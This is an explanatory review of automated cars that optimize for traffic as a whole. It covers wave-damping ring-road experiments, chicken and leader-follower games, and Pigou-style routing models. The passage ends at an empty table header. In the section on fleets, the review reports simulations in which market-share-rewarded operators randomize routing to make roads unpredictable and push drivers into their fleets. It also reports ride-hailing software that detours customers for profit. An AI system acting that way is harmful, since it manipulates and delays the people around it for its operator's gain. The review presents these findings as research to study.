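# System-optimizing AI agents among humans who must predict them: evidence from traffic, groups and markets

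## The question and the ideas it rests on

A system-optimizing agent is an automated agent that aims for the best result for a whole group, even if its own result is worse. For example, suppose cars on a full motorway at rush hour keep speeding up and braking, though there is no accident or roadworks ahead. Software controls the speed of one of these cars. When the car in front pulls away, the automated car holds a steady speed, close to the average of the traffic around it, and a gap opens ahead. When the car in front brakes some seconds later, the gap shrinks, but the automated car keeps the same speed, so the cars behind it do not need to brake either. The driver directly behind sees only a slow car with empty road in front of it.

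Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* that a car keeping to the average speed covers the same distance in the same time as one that surges and brakes, so the driver loses less than it seems. They were trying to dissipate stop-and-go waves, which are bands of braking that travel backwards through dense traffic, often with no outside cause. But much of the benefit goes to people further back, and the driver with the best view of the automated car has little evidence of its purpose.

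A self-interested agent seeks the best result for itself or for the person it serves. In the same spot it would close the gap at once, putting its passenger a few car lengths ahead and passing the next braking on to everyone behind. Ordinary adaptive cruise control, which keeps a chosen speed and a chosen distance to the car in front, serves its own driver in this way. Traffic models usually treat human drivers as self-interested too. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026), for example, assumes that people choose selfishly using local information, while an operator can coordinate automated cars for the good of the system. Treating people as selfish is a simplification, since drivers do wave each other in, but it fairly describes what most drivers expect from a stranger in a queue.

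An agent that gives up its own advantage to help strangers further back does not fit that expectation. When do a minority of such agents help the people around them, when do they make matters worse, and how much of the benefit remains after people learn how the agents behave?

### Mixed autonomy and penetration rate

Mixed autonomy means that automated agents and humans act side by side and affect one another. The penetration rate is the share of vehicles, or agents, that are automated. One automated car in a ring of 22 is a penetration rate of about 4.5%. Stern and colleagues used roughly this arrangement to mimic a low penetration rate on a long stretch of highway.

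*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) describes a stream of traffic with two numbers: the expected share of automated vehicles, P, and a clustering intensity, which measures how much vehicles of the same type bunch together. The second number is needed because P alone doesn't determine where the automated cars are. The simulation builds its line of cars one at a time with a two-state Markov chain, a random process in which the chance that the next car is automated depends only on the type of the car ahead of it. If *a* is the chance that the car behind an automated car is also automated, and *b* is the chance that the car behind a human driver is automated, then keeping the overall share at P requires P = P*a* + (1 − P)*b*.

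When automated cars are clustered, far fewer people have to predict one at close range, even if the penetration rate stays the same. At a penetration rate of 5% with no clustering, *a* and *b* are both 5%, and one human driver in twenty has an automated car directly in front. If *a* rises to 80% at the same penetration rate, *b* falls to about 1%, and only about one human driver in a hundred has an automated car directly in front.

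What counts as automated also matters. The trade magazine Collision Repair Mag reports that 68% of the model-year 2023 vehicles in a US study had adaptive cruise control. MITRE, the not-for-profit research company that compiled the figures, reports that over half had lane centering, which steers to keep a car in the middle of its lane. Those figures cover equipment on new cars, whether or not drivers switch it on. Cars with no human driver are scarce. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company and the US leader, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. None of these figures measures how many cars drive for the benefit of the traffic around them, because that depends on the software's objective, not the equipment.

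### Four conditions for safe coexistence

Whether such agents can "coexist safely" with people is too vague a question to test. Four narrower conditions are testable:

1. The group does better on average with the agents than without them.
2. The agents bring no new instability or danger.
3. People can predict the agents well enough to act safely around them.
4. The benefit survives once people have adapted to the agents.

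Each needs its own kind of evidence. To measure the average effect, researchers compare travel time, fuel use or traffic flow with and without the agents, counting everyone, including the automated car's own passenger. The average can improve while some people end up worse off, and researchers can't tell from it who they are. It can also hide danger, because traffic might run faster on most days but pile up on the worst one. A test for instability therefore has to look at rare events and at whether a small disturbance grows as it passes down a line of cars.

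Prediction is a fact about people: what they expect the agent to do next, and how they act on that expectation. They need not know what the agent is for. The driver behind the slow car can follow it quite safely with no idea of its purpose. (How quickly and surely an observer can infer the purpose is a separate property, legibility.)

The evidence is thinnest on how people adapt over time. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), most models either treat every vehicle as human-like or plan for a single automated car and ignore how the people around it adjust. As automated cars spread, drivers meet them more often and may change the gaps they accept and the distances they keep. No large dataset tracks these changes over time and across different shares of automated cars.

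An automated car can stop benefiting traffic even when people predict its behavior correctly. Suppose the car from the opening scene is on a road with a second lane. Over some weeks, drivers in that lane notice that it always leaves a gap and always slows down when somebody takes the gap, so they start to cut in, changing lanes into a short gap in front of it. Each cut-in makes the automated car brake, and lane changes are themselves a common trigger of stop-and-go waves. Stern and colleagues saw this risk and designed their controllers to avoid gaps large enough to invite lane changes on a multi-lane road. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) includes the possibility in a traffic model by having drivers accept a shorter gap in front of an automated car than in front of a human-driven one.

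### The chicken game

Prediction matters most where two road users want the same piece of road. A standard model for this is the chicken game, which comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two drivers approach a stretch wide enough for only one. Each prefers that the other yield, and the worst result is that neither does. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the first driver's result before the comma.

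| | Second driver yields | Second driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **First driver goes** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

The better choice depends on what the other driver does. If the other driver yields, going earns 3 and yielding earns 2. If the other driver goes, yielding earns 1 and going earns −10. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) gives intersections, lane changes and merges as examples of this problem on the road, and deadlocked negotiations as an example elsewhere.

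These numbers determine how accurate a prediction has to be. Let *p* be the chance that the other driver goes. Going is then worth 3(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 3 − 13*p*, and yielding is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 2 − *p*. Going is better only when *p* is below 1/12, so a driver should go only if more than 11/12 (about 92%) sure that the other will yield. The driver should therefore go if an automated car yields 95% of the time but wait if it yields 90% of the time, so a small error in predicting the car can lead to the wrong choice. A driver who believes the car yields 95% of the time when it actually yields 80% of the time will go, for an expected value of 0.4, when waiting would have been worth 1.8.

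When the two drivers meet repeatedly, they can take turns yielding. Their payoffs add up to 4 whether one of them yields or both do, but mutual yielding is less stable than taking turns because either driver can gain a point by going instead. When they take turns, the driver whose turn it is to go would lose by yielding, and the other would lose far more by going. Over many rounds, each driver averages 2. Taking turns in this way is a form of reciprocity.

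Now suppose one of the two is an automated car that always yields, and the human driver knows it. The human goes every time and earns 3, and the automated car earns 1. This is exploitation, which means taking an advantage from an agent because it is known to yield or cooperate. Nobody crashes and the total is still 4, so an agent whose only objective is the total has no reason within this game to resist.

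### What a leader-follower game adds

In the plain chicken game, both drivers choose at the same time. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits first, knowing how the other will respond. Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* gives the classic example of a driver who rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the window. The other driver's best reply is then to swerve. With the payoffs above, the driver without a steering wheel gets 3 and the other gets 1.

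This is odd, because the winner won by having fewer options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains why this can happen. A person who chooses alone is never worse off for having an extra option, since they can ignore it, but when other players are watching, giving up an option can change what those players do. Announcing a commitment is not enough. The other players can disregard a threat if carrying it out would hurt the player who made it, so the commitment has to be hard to undo.

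Software makes it easy to commit in advance to how cars will respond, because a company can install one driving rule in all of them. People who meet those cars often enough can learn the rule. This gets the cars through a narrow stretch of road first if their rule is to go, but it does not favour them if the rule is to yield, because other people can then go first.

Wang and colleagues apply the same form to a whole stream of traffic at a weaving ramp, a stretch of highway where an entrance and an exit are so close together that joining and leaving vehicles must cross. Drivers going straight can stay in the outer lane, among the crossing traffic, or accept the effort and risk of moving over. The automated cars lead, choosing lanes to minimize total delay. The human drivers follow, each picking the better lane for themselves, until they reach a user equilibrium, in which nobody can shorten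 their own trip by switching. This equilibrium may fall short of the system optimum, the arrangement with the shortest average travel time.

A simpler planner that treats human behaviour as fixed may pick a move that looks good but fails as soon as people respond to it. A leader-follower planner accounts for that response when choosing its move, but the plan depends on how accurately it models the response. If people misread the leader's commitment or never notice it, the calculation no longer holds.

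A system-optimizing leader can also be hard to predict. Suppose that, on the narrow stretch, three cars are close behind the automated one and each loses 1 if it has to brake. Yielding would lower the total from 4 to 1, so the automated car commits to going. If the three cars are behind the human driver instead, the automated car yields. A self-interested leader would go both times, and the human would soon learn to expect that. But a human who cannot see the queues can't tell whether the system-optimizing car will go or yield, and the two will crash if the human goes, wrongly expecting it to yield.

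### Why traffic is the main test case

People already share the road with driverless cars. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. Stumpf writes that the company reportedly plans to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, so many more people would soon drive next to one.

Effects on the road are also measurable, in seconds, metres, litres of fuel and crashes. Operators of driverless cars in the United States must report crashes, including minor ones, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Crash records for human drivers are less complete. The agency estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, and Waymo corrects the human injury figures for this in its published comparison of its cars with human drivers. Crash counts measure danger, however, and a fleet could have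 very few crashes without improving the traffic flow around it.

Recordings from open roads can show how people respond to automated cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used 25,906 highway scenes released by Waymo, with ten measurements a second. They extracted cases where a human driver cut in front of an automated car and cases where one cut in front of another human. Both came from the same traffic, so they can be compared directly.

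In controlled experiments, researchers change one thing and hold the rest steady. Stern and colleagues put 21 or 22 real cars on a circular track 260 metres around, let the drivers produce a stop-and-go wave by themselves, and then switched one car to a wave-damping mode. Shirado and colleagues had 150 pairs of people steer small robot cars towards each other over the internet in a physical version of the chicken game, and varied how much the cars did for them. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* describes another experiment, in which 120 pairs used either physical robot cars or virtual ones.

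These designs do not provide equally good evidence on all four conditions. The circular track has one lane and no merges, each run lasted seven to ten minutes, and the drivers were told not to guess whether the special car was under automatic control. It is a good test of average benefit and stability but provides almost no evidence about adaptation. Pairs who play ten rounds of chicken have time to form habits with each other, though a population of drivers may take years to do so. The open-road recordings show people at whatever stage of familiarity they had reached.

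## Whose benefit an agent optimizes

Drivers on the circular track that Stern and colleagues used had no route to choose, and the wave-damping car gave up little by helping the others. A driver's interest conflicts more with the group's when people choose between roads.

### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads join two towns. The long road always takes 1 hour. The short road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers uses it, so it takes half an hour with half of them on it and an hour with all of them. While anyone remains on the long road, the short road is quicker, so drivers keep switching until they are all on it and every trip takes 1 hour. Nobody can then save time by changing roads, which makes this the user equilibrium.

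With a share *x* of drivers on the short road, the average trip takes (1 − *x*) × 1 + *x* × *x* hours, or 1 − *x* + *x*². This average is lowest at the system optimum, *x* = 1/2, where half the drivers take an hour, half take 30 minutes, and the average is 0.75 hours. Dividing the selfish average by the optimal one gives the price of anarchy, 4/3, which measures how much selfish choice lengthens the average trip.

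Selfish drivers crowd the short road because each ignores the delay they cause to others. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) includes that delay in the altruistic agent's cost. On a road with flow *f*, a selfish driver counts only the travel time, *t*(*f*), while an altruistic agent counts *t*(*f*) + *f* × *t*′(*f*). The second term is the extra delay that one more car causes for everybody on the road. The altruistic agent's cost is 2*x* on the short road and 1 on the long road, so altruists would stop switching at *x* = 1/2, which is the optimum.

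Suppose that a share *a* of the vehicles is automated and system-optimizing, and that all of them take the long road. Everyone else still prefers the short road, which now takes 1 − *a* hours. The average travel time is therefore *a* + (1 − *a*)² hours, for *a* up to one half. Above one half, the additional automated vehicles should take the short road, and the average stays at 0.75 hours.

| Share of system-optimizing cars | Their trip (hours) | Everyone else's trip (hours) | Average (hours) |
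|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9525 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first few cars help the most. One car in five is enough for 64% of the possible saving.

This is Stackelberg routing, a leader-follower game in which a central authority leads by assigning routes to some of the travellers. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) traces the idea to work by Korilis and colleagues in 1997. The result depends a good deal on the authority's rule for assigning routes. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) describes a popular rule called SCALE, which spreads the controlled cars over the roads in the same proportions as the optimum. With *a* = 0.2, SCALE would send half of the controlled cars down each of Pigou's roads, and the average would be 0.91 instead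 of 0.84. The controlled cars on the short road don't lower the average, because selfish drivers would have taken that road anyway.

### Who pays, and why owners might refuse

At *a* = 0.2 the cooperating vehicles take 1 hour and the others take 0.8 hours. Everybody used to take an hour, so people in the cooperating cars are no worse off, but they get none of the improvement. Each of them could save 12 minutes by switching to a car that minimizes its own passenger's travel time. This saving grows as more cars cooperate, reaching half an hour a trip at *a* = 0.5, which gives an owner who pays for the car an obvious reason to refuse to cooperate.

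Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026), in *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, see the same weakness in fleets that people are free to leave. As one remedy, they consider having members take turns on the slower route. In Pigou's example, this works only if the fleet has more than half of the traffic. If 80% of drivers belong, the fleet has to keep only 50% of all traffic on the long road, and its members' trips average about 49 minutes. If 20% belong, all of them have to take the long road every day, so they cannot take turns.

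Payment can work for a small fleet. At *a* = 0.2, suppose each driver on the short road pays the value of 2.4 minutes, and the cooperating owners share the money. There are four payers for each recipient, so each owner receives the value of 9.6 minutes. Everybody then has the equivalent of a 50.4-minute trip, which is better than the original hour, and nobody gains by switching groups. This assumes that people value their time equally and that somebody can collect the money. A Pigouvian toll charges all drivers for the delay they cause and needs no altruists, but Yi and Wei point out that it only guarantees the optimum if everyone responds to it.

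A company that owns a taxi fleet chooses the routing software, even though the passenger is the one who loses time on a slower route. Owning the fleet doesn't make the company care about anyone else's time. *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models ride-hailing companies that maximize profit and may take automated cars off the quickest route with a customer on board. A cap, which a regulator could set, limits the detour.

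The way a city pays a fleet operator can also give the operator a reason to harm other drivers. Jamróz and colleagues simulated 200 drivers and two identical roads over 300 days, with operators that earn money according to their market share. An operator can win customers by sending more of its cars down one road, chosen at random each day. People who drive themselves then can't tell which road will be faster, and some give up and join the fleet. With a single fleet, this attracted more customers than routing for the system optimum, but the results were mixed with two competing fleets. Jamróz and colleagues propose tying part of an operator's pay to the average travel time of the whole system, which made random routing less effective in the simulation.

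### When human drivers cancel the gain

A regulator could also require system-optimizing software. Whether a minority of such cars would help depends on where the selfish drivers already are. In Pigou's example they are all on the short road, so no one takes the place of an automated car that leaves it, and even a few such cars shorten the average trip. Suppose instead that the long road takes 0.6 hours. Selfish drivers then split, with 60% on the short road and 40% on the long one, and every trip takes 0.6 hours. When an automated car moves to the long road, the short road becomes slightly quicker and a human driver switches to it. The average trip time stays the same until automated cars make up 40% of the traffic and no human is left on the long road. It then falls, reaching its minimum of 0.51 hours at 70%. Sharma and Williamson (2009) study this kind of threshold, the smallest controlled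 share that lowers total travel time, in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*.

Wang and colleagues find the same pattern for the weaving ramp. Fewer selfish drivers stay in the outer lane than would be best for traffic as a whole, so altruistic cars all stay there, and human drivers respond by moving over. In the April 2026 model's main example, total delay is flat until about 60% of the controllable vehicles are altruistic and is lowest near 70%. Between those two points, the automated cars' own costs rise sharply. When the researchers mixed cars and drivers with different degrees of altruism, the improvement began only at about 75%.

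Those percentages refer only to vehicles going straight in the outer lane. In the traffic that Wang and colleagues used to calibrate the model, such vehicles made up 800 of every 1,400, so 60% of them would be about a third of all traffic. The calibration data came from a simulator with freely flowing traffic, so the cost formulas may not apply to queues. The model also assumes that human drivers always reach equilibrium. If drivers were slow to notice the easier lane, more of the altruistic cars' benefit would remain than the model predicts.

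A few altruists can make a network slower. Yi and Wei prove that this can't happen on parallel roads like Pigou's, but they show that it can in a network with five routes. One route is a direct road that takes 18.3 units of time even when empty, so selfish drivers use routes that take about 13.9. An altruistic car takes the direct road, adding 4.41 to its own trip, because the other drivers would save a total of 4.89 if they all kept to their routes. But some of them switch routes, which reduces their combined saving to 4.38, so total travel time rises. It keeps rising until about 5% of the vehicles are altruistic, although the increase is only about 0.1%. A leader that anticipated the re-routing could avoid the slowdown, since it could always send its cars where selfish drivers would have gone.

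*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) identifies a class of networks in which even a small group of altruists is guaranteed to help. In these networks, every driver can use every route, and no part of the network exhibits Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's trip longer. In other networks altruists may do harm. In the worst cases analysed in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020), the harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic. These cases are mathematical constructions, so they don't predict what would happen in a particular city.

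### When self-interest is enough

Automated cars can sometimes help a group without being told to. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, trained simulated cars by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. Each car's reward was its own speed minus a penalty for changing lanes. The cars drove on a three-lane ring 1,000 metres long. When they made up 25%, 50% and 75% of the traffic, the maximum flow was respectively 90, 130 and 98 vehicles per hour per lane higher than with the same mix of vehicles under the simulator's ordinary lane-changing rules.

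The gain comes from how the vehicles sort themselves. In this simulation, an automated car stays at least 1 second behind another automated car and 1.25 seconds behind a human driver, while human drivers stay at least 1.5 seconds behind any vehicle. Automated cars therefore take up less road when they follow one another. In one typical run, they gathered in the middle and left lanes and formed platoons (closely spaced lines of vehicles), while more of the human drivers moved to the right lane. Across the runs, the trained cars changed lanes less often than under the ordinary rules, and human drivers changed lanes more often. The sorting freed road space, and Chen and colleagues estimate that human drivers got about 65% of it.

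An automated car that joins a platoon helps both itself and the traffic. In Pigou's road example, no choice does both, and a self-interested automated car would take the short road like everyone else. So the finding depends on the closer following distances, which Chen and colleagues had to assume because they lacked data on current cars. They also assumed that all the automated cars came from one company and shared one decision network. They left out fully congested traffic, where their theory makes a gain unlikely. In the lightest traffic with 25% automated cars, the vehicles had no need to sort themselves. The cars also weren't purely selfish, because the lane-change penalty discouraged a manoeuvre that disturbs other people.

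In some settings, the automated cars ended up slightly slower than in the comparison run, although they were trained to go faster. Chen and colleagues counted a result as leaving no group worse off if each group's average speed stayed within a set tolerance of that run. Human drivers met this test with a tolerance of 1%, but the automated cars needed 4%.

### The average and the people in it

System-optimizing software improves whatever its designer chose to measure. This is often average travel time, which can improve even if most people's trips get longer. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt. After 300 simulated days of ordinary driving, 40% of the drivers switched to automated cars that learned to minimize their own travel time.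 Average travel time over all vehicles improved by 0.5%. It improved by 3.7% for the automated cars but worsened by 1.7% for the remaining human drivers, who made up 60% of the traffic. Although these cars weren't designed to serve the system, a planner who looked only at the average would count them as a success.

Psarou and colleagues then made the automated cars count a tenth of the delay they caused to others, which they measured by rerunning the same day without the car. The human drivers' loss shrank to 1.1%, and the average gain grew to 0.9%. The automated cars' gain rose to 3.8%, but the three runs of the experiment differed from one another by far more than that. Doubling the weight on other people's delay improved the human drivers' result by only another 0.1 percentage point, while it reduced the automated cars' gain by 1.3 points and the average gain by 0.5 points.

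The extra travel time can also fall on a few of the automated cars. In one version of the simulation, only the 10% of automated cars with the greatest effect on traffic had to take other people's delay into account. Their trips became 0.2% longer than before automation, while the other automated cars' trips became 4.2% shorter. These figures don't show how human drivers would have adapted, because the simulation kept their habits fixed once the automated cars arrived.

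A designer who wanted to serve the people on the road could instead seek the lowest average travel time among plans that leave no group slower than before. In Ingolstadt, this objective would rule out the selfish fleet and the fleets that gave other people's delay a tenth or a fifth of full weight. The designer would still have to decide which groups to compare, because the average over all human drivers can improve even when every trip in one district gets longer.

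## How one automated car can remove a traffic wave

A stop-and-go wave wastes fuel and makes the ride less comfortable for everyone who drives through it, so removing one can help all the drivers on the road without making any group's trips longer. But no single driver causes the wave or can see most of it.

### How a wave forms with nothing blocking the road

Suppose a car slows from 8 to 6 metres per second, and the driver behind does the same one second later. The gap between them shrinks by 2 metres. A driver needs less distance at the lower speed and may accept some of that loss. But a driver who wants the distance back has to drop below 6 metres per second for a while, and the next driver then faces a bigger slowdown. *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic* (2021) explains waves on ring roads this way, with each follower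 braking harder to stay safe, so that a small change of speed grows. Eventually a car stops. Cars then leave the front of the stopped group one at a time while others join the back, so the jam moves backwards even though the cars move forwards.

Whether drivers amplify a disturbance depends on how they respond to the car ahead. In the optimal velocity model, a standard description of car-following, each driver has a preferred speed for each gap. Let V′ be the amount by which the preferred speed rises for each extra metre of gap, α how quickly the driver corrects towards the preferred speed, and β how strongly the driver responds to a speed difference with the car ahead. According to *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), traffic on a ring is stable if α + 2β is greater than 2V′. *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?* (Bahavarnia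 and Taha, 2024) models human drivers with α = 0.6, β = 0.9 and V′ = 1.57. For these drivers, α + 2β is 2.4 and 2V′ is 3.14, so small disturbances can grow into waves. Traffic would be stable if the same drivers responded more strongly to speed differences, with β above 1.27.

In an experiment published in 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues spaced 22 real cars evenly around a circular track 230 metres long, with no junctions or other bottlenecks. The drivers all set off at the same speed, but tiny differences in speed grew, and after about five minutes a jam had formed. It travelled backwards around the track at about the speed of jams on highways.

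In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (2013), Tadaki, Kikuchi and other members of the same group ran a larger test indoors, on a 314-metre ring in a baseball stadium. They varied the number of cars from 10 to 40 and gave the drivers a target speed of 30 km/h. Traffic stayed smooth with 25 cars, was sometimes smooth and sometimes jammed with 28 to 30, and jammed with 32 to 34. These results come mostly from the second day. On the first day, speeds did not vary more as the ring filled up, even with 40 cars, apparently because extremely cautious driving prevented waves from forming.

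### String stability and a worked example

Traffic is string stable if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car. *Network traffic instability in a two-ring system with automated driving* (2019) distinguishes this from local stability, which means that one car, or a short line of cars, settles down after the car ahead brakes. A car can settle down and still pass on a slightly larger disturbance than it received, so testing one car at a time can miss string instability.

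Molnár, Hopka and colleagues (2022) explain in *Virtual Rings on Highways* that the effect of a line of cars on a disturbance is the product of the effects of each car. If each of 22 drivers on a ring changes speed by 1.05 times as much as the car ahead, a disturbance grows by a factor of 1.05²², or about 2.9, each lap. A dip in speed of 0.5 metres per second becomes almost 1.5 after one lap and 4.3 after two.

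If an automated car that passes on only 0.3 of the disturbance replaces one of the drivers, the lap factor becomes 1.05²¹ × 0.3, or about 0.84. The dip of 0.5 shrinks to 0.42 after one lap and to below 0.25 after four. The other 21 people drive exactly as before, each still making the disturbance a little worse.

This automated car could compensate for at most 24 such drivers. With 25, the lap factor would be 1.02 and the wave would slowly grow. If each driver amplified by 1.10 instead of 1.05, the limit would be 12.

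Theoretical results differ on how many human drivers one automated car can stabilize, because they make different assumptions about the car. Cui, Seibold and colleagues, in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow via a Single Autonomous Vehicle*, found that one car is enough to stabilize traffic in idealized conditions with no random disturbances. Bahavarnia and Taha put realistic limits on how strongly the automated car can respond. In their main example, one car can stabilize at most 184 human drivers, and 400 drivers need three automated cars. The best settings made the car hold its own speed as firmly as the limits allowed and respond as little as possible to the car ahead. With these settings, traffic takes longer to settle. The analysis also covers only small disturbances, and a real car that barely responded to the one ahead would need a large gap to be safe. Molnár and colleagues show that if human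 drivers amplify disturbances, no automated car that responds to the car ahead can compensate for an unlimited number of those drivers.

### What the simple example leaves out

A real driver's amplification factor depends on the frequency of the disturbance. People may absorb quick changes of speed but amplify slow ones, so the calculation has to work for every frequency. Timing also matters on a ring, because a disturbance sustains itself only if it returns in phase with the motion of the car that started it.

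The disturbance also grows less regularly than a constant factor of 1.05 per car would imply. In *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014) had 25 cars follow one another along an open road in the Chinese city of Hefei, behind a leader who tried to keep a constant speed. From each car to the next, the variation in speed rose by roughly equal steps when the leader was slow and by shrinking steps when the leader was faster, whereas a constant factor would have made each step larger than the last. This may be partly because people don't keep a fixed gap at a given speed. One driver's gap went from about 15 metres to more than 30 while the car's speed stayed close to 25 km/h.

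Some human traffic may not amplify disturbances into waves. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) selected a run in which 25 human drivers in Hefei, led by a car averaging 39 km/h, formed no organized wave. A simulated line of cars under commercial cruise control did produce waves. They suggest that people absorb disturbances by leaving disproportionately long gaps at speeds above about 24 km/h. One calm run in a single lane can't show that human traffic is generally stable, and in Jiang and colleagues' runs some cars near the back varied in speed by more than 20 km/h. Still, the calm run is a good reason not to assume that every driver amplifies every disturbance by the same factor, and an automated car can help less where people already damp disturbances.

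The worked example also follows one disturbance until it fades, but real drivers keep creating new ones. Drummond (2020), in *Impact of Disturbances on Mixed Traffic Control with Autonomous Vehicles*, proves that no controller in a model of the ring can remove the effect of such disturbances unless they add up to zero. A single car can at best keep them from growing into a wave.

### The field experiments

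Stern and colleagues rebuilt Sugiyama's ring with a circumference of 260 metres, partly to fit larger American cars. The 21 cars averaged about 5 metres long, which left an average gap of about 7.3 metres. One was the University of Arizona's Cognitive and Autonomous Test (CAT) Vehicle. Its software could control its speed, but a trained driver always steered. University employees drove the other cars. A camera in the middle of the ring tracked every car, and a logger in each one recorded fuel use.

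The researchers considered a wave to have formed once the standard deviation of the cars' speeds passed 2.5 metres per second. That took 79 seconds in experiment A, 55 in B and 161 in C. They let each wave run for at least 45 seconds before trying to remove it.

### Experiment A: holding a chosen speed

The software in experiment A used a rule called FollowerStopper. The researchers chose a desired speed, *U*, close to the traffic's average speed, and the car held that speed whenever it had enough room. The room it needed depended on the closing speed, *c*, which is how much faster the automated car is going than the car ahead. If the car ahead is going at least as fast, *c* is zero. The published settings give the following rule, with gaps in metres and speeds in metres per second.

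| Gap to the car ahead | Commanded speed |
|---|---|
| More than 6 + *c*² | U |
| Between 5.25 + *c*²/2 and 6 + *c*² | Between the speed of the car ahead and U, higher for longer gaps |
| Between 4.5 + *c*²/3 and 5.25 + *c*²/2 | Between zero and the speed of the car ahead, higher for longer gaps |
| 4.5 + *c*²/3 or less | Zero |

If the car ahead is going faster than U, the rule uses U instead of that car's speed. The rule includes *c*² terms because the distance a car needs to lose its extra speed grows with the square of that extra speed.

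Suppose U is 7.5 and the automated car is doing 7.5 when the car ahead slows to 5.5. The closing speed is 2, so the boundaries are at 5.83, 7.25 and 10 metres. If the gap is 9 metres, the car is in the second row of the table, and the commanded speed is

5.5 + (7.5 − 5.5) × (9 − 7.25) / (10 − 7.25) ≈ 6.8 metres per second.

The car ahead has slowed by 2 metres per second, and the automated car begins to slow by about 0.7. At that moment it passes on a little over a third of the disturbance, close to the 0.3 in the worked example.

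With a gap of 11 metres, the automated car would not slow at all. With a gap of 6.5 metres, FollowerStopper would command only 2.6 metres per second, less than half the speed of the car ahead, and the drivers behind would get a worse disturbance than if the automated car had copied its leader. FollowerStopper therefore damps a wave only if the car has room in front. Once the wave has gone and the two cars are moving at equal speeds, any gap above 6 metres is enough to hold the speed U, and the average gap on the ring was 7.3 metres.

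The researchers switched the rule on at 126 seconds with U set to 6.5 metres per second. This weakened the wave but did not remove it. They raised U to 7.0 and then to 7.5, which gave the best results of the three experiments. Compared with the period when the wave was uncontrolled, fuel use fell by 42.5% and hard braking almost disappeared.

They then raised U to 8.0 metres per second, and a wave came back. The automated car's target speed was now higher than the speed of the traffic, so it closed the gap ahead of it and had to brake like everyone else. Throughput, the number of cars passing a point per hour, fell from 2,085 to 1,952. Lowering U to 7.5 damped the wave again, and when the human driver took back control of the speed, the wave reappeared. The repeated switching is good evidence that the automated car smoothed the traffic. It also shows that a small error matters, since a setting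 just half a metre per second above the best one brought back the wave.

### Experiment B: a person does the smoothing

In experiment B, a human driver, one of the paper's co-authors, did the same job after extensive practice. An observer calculated the average speed of the previous lap, and the driver tried to hold the CAT Vehicle at that speed, slowing down only for safety. The target was 14 miles per hour at first and later 16 (about 7.15 metres per second).

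Fuel use fell by 22.1% at the higher speed, and hard braking fell by 76.2%. When the driver went back to closing gaps like everyone else, both returned almost exactly to their earlier levels. Automation is therefore not essential, as long as somebody knows the right speed and is willing to leave a gap while the car ahead pulls away.

The software did better than the human driver, but comparing the two runs is not fair. The wave in experiment A was stronger at the start, and the human driver never tried a target speed as high as 7.5 metres per second.

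### Experiment C: finding the average speed without help

Experiment C added a 22nd car and removed the outside observer. The CAT Vehicle averaged its own speed over the last 38 seconds, roughly one lap, and used that average as its desired speed. This works because cars can't pass each other on a single-lane ring, so they must all average nearly the same speed over a lap.

The researchers call this a proportional-integral controller with saturation. A proportional-integral controller corrects for both the present error and errors that have built up over time. Saturation means the rule has limits, which here apply when the gap becomes very short or very long.

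The car's target speed equals its recent average speed when the gap is 7 metres or less. For longer gaps, the target rises linearly, reaching 1 metre per second above the average at 30 metres, so the car gradually closes the gap.

Software then turns the target speed into a speed command many times a second. It uses a safety distance that is never less than 4 metres. If the gap to the car ahead is at least 2 metres longer than this distance, each new command is halfway between the previous command and the target. As the gap shrinks below that, the command depends more on the speed of the car ahead, and at the safety distance the automated car matches that speed. At these shorter gaps, the automated car protects its passenger but does little to smooth the traffic.

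This controller removed the first wave, but a second one formed while the controller was running and took time to damp. The controller also slowed the traffic slightly.

### How large the gains were

The table compares the period when each wave first ran freely with the best period under control. Every number covers all the cars on the ring.

| | A: FollowerStopper | B: trained human | C: self-estimated average |
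|---|---|---|---|
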